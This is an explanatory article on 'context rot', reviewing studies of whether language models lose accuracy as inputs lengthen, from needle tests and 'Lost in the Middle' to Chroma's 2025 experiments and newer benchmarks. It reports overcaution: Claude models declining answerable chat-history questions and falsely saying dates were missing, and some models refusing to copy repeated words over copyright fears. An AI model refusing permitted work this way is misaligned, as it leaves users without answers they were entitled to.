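# Context rot: do language models get worse as their input grows?

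## Long inputs, needle tests and "lost in the middle"

Context rot is the claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, become less reliable as their input gets longer, even when the task stays simple and the input fits within the model's limit. A July 2025 technical report from the company Chroma popularized the term, though researchers had been measuring how models handle long inputs since at least 2023. This matters because people now give models whole books, legal files and code repositories, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, accumulate long records of their own work.

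A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Google estimates that 100 tokens in its Gemini models are about 60 to 80 English words. The context is all the text a model has available when it produces its next token, including its own earlier output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. In 2023, the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had a window of about 4,000 tokens. By 2025, several models had windows of more than a million tokens, enough for multiple novels.

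Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To produce the next token, the model compares its current position with the earlier tokens and gives each one an attention weight, with the weights summing to one. It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats this process through many layers. In the standard design, the model can draw on any token in the window, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model gives enough weight to the one sentence that matters among hundreds of thousands of other tokens.

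People use "context rot" for two claims. The weaker claim is that performance often falls as inputs grow, and the stronger one is that length by itself causes the fall. These are hard to separate because longer inputs usually also contain more passages that look like the right one. If a model answers worse from 50 documents than from five, that supports the weaker claim, but the drop may have happened because the 45 extra documents contained plausible wrong answers. To support the stronger claim, an experiment has to add length while keeping everything else about the task the same.

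### The needle test and its critics

In 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt published what became the standard test of how models handle long inputs. He hid one sentence about San Francisco (the needle) in a long series of essays by the investor Paul Graham (the haystack) and asked the model about it. He varied the amount of essay text and the depth of the sentence within it, and recorded how well the model did at each combination.

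The test is simple to run at any length, and a model cannot easily pass it from general knowledge. AI companies adopted it quickly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Anthropic, xAI and AI21 among the developers that relied on needle tests or similar ones. A near-perfect score suggests that a model can reach every part of its window, so it looked like proof that the model handled long inputs well. But retrieving a sentence is a very easy task, and passing it doesn't show that a model can do harder things with a long text.

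One criticism of the test is that a model can pass it by matching words. In a typical version, the needle gives "the special magic number for long-context" and the question repeats that phrase. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles without that overlap. In one example, the needle says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they had on short texts.

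Those models are now old, but small open models still show the pattern. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on the NoLiMa questions drops from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's drops from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B drops only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same lengths. The steepness of the decline therefore depends heavily on the kind of question, not just on length. Models with four or seven billion parameters are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

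The other main criticism of the needle test is that it only requires finding a single fact. Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote 13 tasks of varying difficulty. In some, the model must find several needles. In another, one line gives the variable X1 the value 12345, a line much further on sets X2 equal to X1, a third sets X3 equal to X2, and the model must name every variable that holds 12345. In others, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list, so the answer depends on the whole input. The team tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all did almost perfectly on the plain needle test, and their developers claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens for all of them, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

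"Satisfactorily" here means better than the small model Llama2-7B did at 4,000 tokens. The figure of one half depends on this threshold, which Hsieh and colleagues chose, but the downward trend does not. Only Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro stayed above the threshold at every length. The design supports only the weaker claim about context rot, because some of the tasks become harder as they become longer. In one of the word-counting tasks, the number of common words to find stays fixed while the number of uncommon words grows with the input.

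The criticism persists in *HELM Long Context*, a public leaderboard for recent models that Mai and Attia (2025) set up at Stanford. They included two RULER tasks but left out the plain needle test because they considered accepting a long input different from using it well. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) found that seven models scored lower when the needle, the passage containing the answer, was short, and that their scores then depended more on its position.

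### Lost in the middle

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The team gave models 2,655 real Google search queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, text that resembles the needed fact but does not answer the question. A retrieval system had picked the passages most relevant to the query among those without the answer. The team then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list.

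Accuracy was highest when the right passage came first or last and lowest when it came in between. The figures for the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo show the size of the effect.

| Passages in the input | Right passage first | Worst tested position in between | Right passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.5% | 63.7% |

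With no passages, the same model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training. It did worse when given 20 or 30 passages with the answer near the middle.

Going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the right passage came first and by 10.5 points at the worst position, so added length hurt most in the middle. With the right passage first, the largest drop came from adding the first nine distractors, which totaled fewer than a thousand tokens. The model scored 88.6% with only the right passage and 76.9% with the distractors added. Competing content is a likelier cause of that drop than length. When random Wikipedia passages replaced the distractors, every model's accuracy rose, though the models still had trouble using the whole input.

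The depth of the U differed widely between models. With 20 passages, Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored 59.9% when the answer was at the start, 55.9% at its lowest point and 60.1% when the answer was at the end. Its score dropped by about four points, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A second task tested only matching. Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs made of random identifiers and asked for the value that belonged to one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs, an input of about 15,000 tokens, but scored 100% when the team put the question before the list as well as after it. This is probably because models of this type process each token using only the tokens before it. If the question comes only at the end, the model processes the whole list before it reaches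 the key it has to look up. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so models probably fail the two tasks for somewhat different reasons.

The study did not settle on a cause for the U. It resembles the serial-position effect in psychology, in which people tend to remember the first and last items of a list best. Model size had some effect. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the smallest was biased only toward the end of the input, while the two larger ones showed the full U.

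### How the finding has aged

Recent models largely no longer show the effect on simple factual questions. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), McKinnon of Google spread 20 invented snippets of dialogue evenly through the script of the television series *Friends* (in one, Monica's favorite ice cream is honey lavender) and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 26 questions about them in a single query. Gemini answered all 26 correctly at each of the seven input lengths tested, the longest of which was 92% of the model's limit of about 1.05 million tokens.

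A dip like the one in GPT-3.5-Turbo would have shown up clearly in this test. But the questions were easy. A question about Monica's favorite ice cream flavor invites word matching, and McKinnon notes that the test had no paraphrased questions or competing facts. McKinnon lists training that emphasizes needle tests among the possible reasons for the improvement. If that is right, the perfect score partly reflects training for this kind of test.

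A broader retest, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), found a similar result. It reran 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Queen and Zou fitted a trend for each finding and called it expired if they estimated that a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the trouble with finding facts in the middle of long contexts. The label describes the trend across models, so, as Queen and Zou point out, the effect can stay strong in some individual models. They also repeated each experiment in its original setup, which for a finding from 2023 presumably means inputs that are short by today's standards.

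Position can still matter a great deal when the model has to work something out. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from Chinese developers by placing a grade-school math problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text was 64,000 tokens of other math problems with worked solutions, the small Qwen 2.5-7B solved 94% of the target problems at the end and none of those in the middle. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell almost as far, from 96% to 8%. Newer models did much better in the same test. Three of the four scored within six points of their end-of-input result when the problem was in the middle, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the successor to MiMo-v2-Flash, dropped 32 points, compared with its predecessor's 88.

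When the surrounding text consisted of math problems without solutions, all four newer models still lost 16 to 56 points of accuracy in the middle of the input, depending on model and length.

This is only partly the old effect in a new setting. Neutral filler, meaning text that is unrelated to the question and does not compete with the needed fact, did little harm to most of the five older models. MiMo-v2-Flash, which had collapsed among worked solutions, did slightly better in the middle of 64,000 tokens of news and Wikipedia prose than at the end. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5-7B, which lost about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens of such prose. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. It seems the model had often solved or copied the wrong problem, which is an understandable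 mistake when the input contains a hundred unanswered problems in a row. Zhang and colleagues concede that interference from distractors may describe some of their results better than sensitivity to position does.

Sample size is another reason to be cautious about all such retests. Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence*, tried to reproduce position effects in current models that answer from retrieved documents. They found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation, and that a small set could hide or exaggerate an effect of document order. When a real retrieval system supplied the documents, the effects of order and input size also depended heavily on the quality of the retrieval and on which model answered.

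That warning applies to evidence on both sides. McKinnon used 26 questions, so at most a few tested any one stretch of the script. Zhang and colleagues used 50 problems per condition and estimate a margin of error of up to 14 points on each score. A fall from 96% to 8% far exceeds that margin, but many of their smaller drops don't. In the runs with worked solutions, only six of 27 comparisons passed their strict significance test, and three of those six came from Qwen 2.5-7B.

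## Chroma's experiments of July 2025

The tests described so far mostly leave the stronger claim open, because their longer inputs also had more competing text or harder tasks. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tried to test length on its own. In their main experiments, they kept the question and the needle fixed, varied the amount of surrounding text, and attributed the resulting fall in accuracy to length. They also tested models on chat histories and on copying repeated words. Some of these experiments support the conclusion much better than others.

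The team tested 18 models: seven from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, three from Google and three from Alibaba. They included some of the strongest of the time, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every model took part in every experiment. The haystacks were Paul Graham's essays, which Kamradt had also used, and a collection of research papers. The team ran each combination of needle and haystack at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The needle experiments took 194,480 model calls, of which the models refused 69.

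GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The team adjusted the model's grading instructions until its grades matched human grades on more than 99% of about 500 sample answers. The team used the same sample to adjust the grader and to check it, so agreement on other answers may be a little lower.

### The needle experiments

For each haystack, the team picked a common theme and wrote a question about it. Graham often gives writing advice, so the question for his essays asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate. The team then wrote eight needles that answered the question, some in nearly the same words and some less directly. It measured how closely each needle resembled the question using embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists as vectors, and a value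 of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The needles' similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the research papers.

Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The better models could find even the least similar needles at short lengths, so those questions were not too hard for them. The result agrees with NoLiMa's, but Chroma's test isolates the effect of similarity better, because by Chroma's count 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs also require outside knowledge.

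The needle's position made no notable difference in this experiment, so the "lost in the middle" effect alone does not explain the decline with length.

For the distractor experiment, the team chose a needle that closely matched its question, so that models would normally find it easily. In the essay version, the classmate's best tip was "to write every week." The team also wrote four distractors: a tip from a college professor, the classmate's worst advice, a tip from a high school classmate, and advice that the speaker once considered the best, "but not anymore." Models received the needle alone, with one distractor, or with all four scattered through the haystack.

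A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. In "Lost in the Middle," longer inputs contained more distractors, but Chroma kept the number fixed as the haystack grew, so additional planted wrong answers cannot explain the trend. When the team hid the essay needle among research papers, the distractor about the high-school classmate lowered accuracy the most. That distractor and the one about the worst advice appeared most often in wrong answers. Claude models, especially Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one.

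The team also tested whether a needle is harder to find when it resembles the text around it, by placing both sets of needles in both haystacks. In Graham's essays, models did significantly better with the needles from the research-paper set, which were about search technology, than with the ones about writing. In the research papers, models did about equally well with both sets, even though the sets differed more in their similarity to the haystack (0.654 against 0.394, compared with 0.529 against 0.368 in the essays). The two sets also answered different questions, and one question may be easier. Chroma concludes only that two topics are too few to support a general rule.

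Finally, the team shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order. All 18 models did better on the shuffled haystacks, even though one might expect a stray sentence to be easier to spot in a coherent essay than in a jumble. The shuffled haystacks had the same sentences and the same length as the originals, so the arrangement of a text affects accuracy separately from its length.

Chroma argues that, with the needle and question fixed, input length must be the main cause of the decline. The design doesn't fully support this, because a longer haystack also has more sentences that a model could confuse with the answer. The team chose writing advice for the essay needles because it was a common theme in the essays, which makes this a serious concern. Ten times as much text from Graham's essays probably contains about ten times as much writing advice. The team confirmed that none of the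 ten passages closest to the question answered it, but the distractor experiment showed that passages that come close to answering a question can also hurt performance.

Chroma's results partly support this objection. When needles about search technology were in Graham's essays, where little else resembled them, the best models appeared about equally accurate at every length. But accuracy still fell when needles about writing were in the research papers, where they were just as out of place. Competition from similar passages is probably only part of the explanation.

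The report also describes a Google test called Latent List, which gives another reason to doubt that filler ever affects performance only through its length. A model must work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a list in a Python program, which researchers pad with irrelevant lines. Operations that cancel each other out lowered performance more than commands that only print text.

### Chat histories

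Chroma also tried a more realistic task, using LongMemEval, an existing benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations with an AI assistant. Chroma chose questions about facts that had changed over time, about when things happened, and about information spread over several conversations. After removing 38 that were ambiguous or unanswerable, it had 306. Models answered each question once with the full chat history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300 tokens.

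All the models did significantly better with the short version. Some models could reason, meaning they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning raised their scores on both versions, but they still scored higher on the short one.

This is the most useful of Chroma's experiments for a developer deciding whether to give a chatbot its entire history. It supports the weaker claim about context rot well, but it is poor evidence for the stronger claim because the task changes along with the length. The short version gives the model the relevant passages, while the long version requires it to find them first. Some of the long histories also contained passages that only seemed relevant. The experiment used only two lengths, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply at some point.

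The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, but it did, and the answer was six days. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were so cautious that they did worse on the full histories than older Claude models.

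Counting a mistaken "I cannot determine" as wrong is fair, since the model had the information and failed to use it. But most users would prefer that reply to an invented number, and both count equally as errors in an accuracy score. The size of the gap therefore depends on how readily a model guesses as well as on how much information it can find.

### Repeated words

In the last experiment, the models only had to copy a text exactly. Each text was one word repeated many times with a single odd word in it, such as "apple" over and over with one "apples." The texts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and the odd word appeared in many places. Chroma used seven pairs of words, with 1,090 prompts for each pair. It scored the copies by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, and adjusted the result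 for length.

Every model did worse as the strings grew. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Many repeated the common word until they reached their output limit, while others stopped too early. At around 500 to 750 words, most of the Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input. Given 5,000 words of "golden," the small model Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

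Some models did not attempt every prompt. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time, in some cases on the grounds that copying the text might reproduce copyrighted material. GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of the time, typically on texts of around 2,500 words or more. Chroma left these cases out of the scores and reported them separately. It dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter had blocked 60% of its outputs.

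These failures reveal little about how well models read long inputs, because the test requires an output as long as the input. Suppose a model has a constant one-in-10,000 chance of losing its place at each word, and gets everything after that point wrong. On average it would copy about 99.9% of a 25-word string correctly but only 63% of a 10,000-word string. Scores could therefore fall with length even if context rot did not exist. Chroma correctly points out that a model's output becomes part of its context, but the test cannot separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of having more chances to make a mistake.

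Chroma also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 128 tokens. It left out o3, which did not allow such a limit. The results therefore show little about how models do the task when they can plan or keep count.

### Missing numbers and a commercial interest

Chroma presents most of its accuracy results as charts, without tables, so readers can see that scores fall but cannot easily tell by how much or compare models exactly. For someone building a product, a drop of three points would have very different consequences from a drop of 40.

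Chroma also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It makes search software that finds relevant passages for a model, and this kind of search is the main alternative to putting everything into the context window. Two of the report's three authors, Troynikov and Huber, co-founded the company. Readers raised the conflict of interest as soon as the third, Hong, posted the report on Hacker News. One of them thought the thesis was correct but still wanted people to know about the bias. The conflict is a good reason to check the results, and others can do so because Chroma published its code, its needles and its cleaned set of chat questions.

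Another commenter in the thread objected that longer contexts sometimes help, and cited research that found large gains from filling a model's context with examples of the task. This is compatible with Chroma's results, because good examples give the model useful information, whereas Chroma mostly added text that the model did not need. The experiments are therefore a better argument against irrelevant text than against long inputs in general.

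Chroma does not explain why performance falls. It suggests that the structure of a text may influence how attention works, especially in long inputs, and leaves the question to research on the internal workings of models.

### Do newer models still decline?

The models Chroma tested are now well over a year old. For newer models, the closest comparison comes from MRCR and GraphWalks, two benchmarks whose results some developers report by input length.

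Google introduced MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), and OpenAI later released an open version. As Mai and Attia describe the test, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Several of the requests are identical, for example "write a poem about tapirs." At the end, the model must reproduce one of the responses to these identical requests, such as the second poem about tapirs, and put a random code in front of it. An answer without the code scores zero. Otherwise the score depends on how closely the answer matches the right text, so an average of 74% does not mean that 74% of the answers were correct.

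Mai and Attia's HELM Long Context has five tasks: MRCR, two tasks from RULER, multiple-choice questions about novels, and summaries of novels. They tested ten models with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, using 100 examples per task, but no input was longer than 128,000 tokens. Their leaderboard is useful for comparing models at moderate lengths but doesn't show how they perform near a million tokens.

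Developers' own figures go further. The hardest common version of MRCR has eight identical requests. CodingFleet, a company blog, reproduces scores by input length from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for that model and for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, K stands for thousands of tokens, and a dash means neither source gives a score.

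| Model | 4K–8K | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 84.9% | – | 26.3% |

Models from early 2026 still got much worse as their input grew. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on short conversations but scored only 36.6% on the longest ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at around 200,000 tokens but did worse than any other model in the table near a million. Differences of a few points probably mean little, since GPT-5.5 scored lower between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens (83.1%) than in the next, longer band.

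GPT-6 Astra clearly breaks this pattern. It made no errors between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and lost less than four points in the longest band, where GPT-5.6 Sol had lost almost 18. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI models, commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the persistent problems with long contexts, and on this test that seems right. MRCR is also much harder than the original needle test, because the model has to tell apart eight near-identical candidates. A steep decline is evidently avoidable, at least for this kind of retrieval.

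Such results depend on the range of lengths tested. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal blog, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 had a flat curve on MRCR, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that length became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a window of a million tokens. Astra's scores are not limited to the shorter range, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* also lists the model's window as a million tokens.

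There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI ran the test itself and reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. It gave no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models in the Astra announcement, so the improvement may be specific to OpenAI. As with needle tests, developers can train models for MRCR, and a high score does not show that a model can do harder work with a long text.

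GraphWalks is closer to a test of reasoning. The model receives a list of links between nodes, which are named by random strings of characters, and has to follow the links. In the main version, it does a breadth-first search from one node, finding all the nodes one link away, then all the nodes two links away, and so on. Agentpedia, a secondary source that draws on Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

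These declines are hard to interpret because a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger graph, with more links for the model to search through. As Chroma noted in 2025, this makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from the effect of a more complex task. A simpler version asks only which nodes link directly to a given node, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at a million tokens. That suggests it could find individual links almost anywhere in the input, and that much of its trouble with the main version came from the search itself.

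Scores by input length on these two tests are hard to find for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Even for Claude Fable 5.1, the contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists only one test, ProgramBench, under long context. GPT-6.2 Astra may well match its predecessor, and Anthropic and Google may have made similar progress, but the scores above are not evidence of either.

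## Is length itself the cause?

Chroma's experiments also don't settle whether length itself is the cause. Two later studies tried to separate length from content and came to opposite conclusions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that models got worse at solving problems even when the added text was blank or hidden. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) found that irrelevant text barely hurt performance when a model only had to look up a number, while competing statements hurt it badly. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement.

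### How the evidence loses attention

A model calculates attention weights with a formula called softmax. It first gives every earlier token a score for how well that token matches what it is looking for. Suppose the evidence, the token the model needs, has score s, and the n other tokens have scores s₁ to sₙ. The evidence then gets this share of the attention:

a = e^s / (e^s + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

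Here e is about 2.718, so each extra point of score makes a token count 2.7 times as much.

Suppose the evidence token scores 12 and 32,000 other tokens score 0. The evidence contributes e^12, or about 162,755, and each other token contributes 1, so the evidence gets 162,755 / 194,755, or about 84%, of the attention. Adding three more tokens that also score 12 cuts its share to about 24%, although the input is barely longer.

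Now suppose there are no rivals, and the evidence scores only 8. It contributes about 2,981, so its share is about 9% with the 32,000 irrelevant tokens, compared with 97% if there were only 100 of them.

The formula therefore allows both effects. A strong match can still get much of the attention amid a lot of irrelevant text, but not when a few other passages match almost as well. A weak match can lose most of its attention to irrelevant text alone if there is enough of it. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that the evidence's lead in score must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee the evidence a fixed share of attention. In the example, ten times as much filler would require a lead about 2.3 points larger. Training may well provide such slow growth. Real models also combine many sets of attention weights across many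 layers, so only experiments can show which effect matters in practice.

### Models that can recite a problem but not solve it

Du and colleagues split each short problem into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school math), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In a fourth task, the model had to add three numbers from a list of 50.

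In a separate run, the team asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as without padding. Yet its accuracy in answering the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

This is the clearest case in the study. On the addition task, accuracy fell much further, from 96% to 11%, but exact recitation also fell by 17 points. The recitation check has a weakness on MMLU too. It shows that the model can copy the evidence when told to, but in the scored run the model had to answer immediately with an option number and may not have drawn on the evidence as fully.

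The team then tried to stop the padding from distracting the model. It replaced the essays with whitespace, then moved the whitespace in front of the evidence so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally, it masked the padding, which hides those tokens from the model's attention but keeps the positions they take up. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost at 30,000 tokens of padding.

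| Task | Score without padding | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Whitespace before the evidence | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Addition | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

The unpadded scores varied by up to about two points between variants, and each loss is relative to that variant's own unpadded score. The table omits HumanEval because the paper gives conflicting whitespace figures for it.

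On MMLU, all four kinds of padding lowered scores by about the same amount, which is hard to explain by distraction. On the addition task, content and distance clearly mattered as well, since whitespace did much less harm than essays, and less still when the numbers were next to the question. The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU but gained 6.2 on GSM8K, and both models still solved every addition problem. The paper's results for a Claude model are unreliable because two of the four rows are identical and the model version differs between the text and the table. The team did not test recitation on the commercial models because those models sometimes refused,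 so the finding that accuracy falls "despite perfect retrieval" is based only on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The study also proposes a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant text, then solves the problem in a new prompt containing only that text and the question. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also added 5.6 points when there was no padding, so shortening the input probably accounts for most, but not all, of the gain.

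Recite-then-solve only works if the model can find the right text. GPT-4o gained at most four points from it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, where the model has to pick out the relevant documents itself. The method also shortens the input and removes distracting text at the same time, so its success doesn't show whether the length or the distracting text did the harm.

### Neutral filler and rival statements

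Liu used a simpler task. Each input contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," and the model had to give the code. Liu compared inputs of equal length in which the rest of the text was one of three things: neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), statements in the same wording that gave codes for randomly chosen nouns, or masked filler.

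Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral filler from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With rival statements, its accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.21. Three of the other four models also did well with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B had dropped to 0.91 at about 2,000.

Much of the contrast comes from contradictions in the input. Liu drew the nouns from a list of only 51, so some rival statements gave a different code for the river. An input of 32,000 tokens had about 50 such contradictions on average. Nothing in the wording marks 4821 as the correct code, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

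On inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models scored 0.97 to 1.00 when no statement contradicted the evidence and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did. Statements that only shared the wording lowered scores little. Every input of 4,000 tokens or more had at least one contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether thousands of similar but compatible statements would lower scores.

Liu also measured how much attention the model gave the evidence in each of 126,473 trials. The logarithm of that attention weight accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length accounted for only 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

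This fits the softmax account well, but the comparison is somewhat biased against length as a predictor, because the inputs ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens while their content ranged from harmless to contradictory. Attention was still the far better predictor from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in the two models Liu tested at those lengths, but that is also only a fourfold range. In inputs without contradictions, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu did not test whether changing the attention weights changed performance, so attention predicts the loss but may not cause it.

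### Are masked and blank tokens fair tests of length?

Masking helps isolate the effect of length because the model cannot attend to anything in the padding. But it also leaves the evidence and the question tens of thousands of positions apart with nothing visible between them, which does not occur in training.

In Liu's lookup task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 when it could attend to the neutral filler and 0.48 to 0.54 when Liu masked the same filler. The input length and the position of the evidence were the same, so the masking itself must have lowered the scores. Du and colleagues' masking result may therefore partly measure how models react to unusual gaps in the text they can attend to.

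The result holds up, but researchers disagree about what it means. When Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens.

Whitespace may have a similar problem. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with neutral filler that brought the input to 4,096 tokens. With masked filler it scored 53.9%, and with visible whitespace only 36.0%. The whitespace itself is a likelier cause of that last drop than length, because neutral text of the same length lowered the score by less than two points. Thousands of blanks in a row are probably also rare in training. Liu, however, treats the whitespace result as a sign that length can still hurt reasoning.

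Du and colleagues' best remaining evidence is therefore their first experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost 24.2 points on MMLU. The filler was Graham's essays, which are ordinary text and have little connection to most MMLU questions. Liu did not test visible neutral filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the newer study doesn't contradict that result.

### Lookup among plausible wrong passages

Other experiments show that distractors can do harm without contradicting the evidence. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept inputs at fixed lengths of up to 128,000 tokens and varied the share of hard distractors, those on the same topic as the question. Raising the share from zero to 10% usually did disproportionate damage. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, it caused 58% of the total drop in performance.

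Attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. The correct passage scored about 7 to 10 points higher than a repeated filler sentence but only 2 to 3 points higher than a hard distractor. On average, a token in a hard distractor therefore received about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler. Once a few hard distractors are present, they already receive most of the attention that goes to wrong passages, so adding more has less effect.

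*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. Every input contained 50 distractors, and accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one easily confused decoy and to 33% with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials.

However, Gao and colleagues found that removing text that hardly competes also helped. They began with 131,000 tokens, of which about 20% were hard distractors and most of the rest random Wikipedia passages. They removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens were left, and accuracy rose even though all the hard distractors remained. Down to 47,000 tokens, it rose about as much as in a parallel experiment where they removed hard distractors instead.

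This is evidence against the view that length always does little harm in lookup tasks. The result may differ from Liu's because the question matches the evidence less strongly. Liu's question repeats the wording of the evidence almost exactly, while a real question about a Wikipedia passage often matches it less closely. In the worked example, the same filler barely affects evidence with a score of 12 but overwhelms evidence with a score of 8. Random Wikipedia passages may also compete with the evidence a little more than random numbers do.

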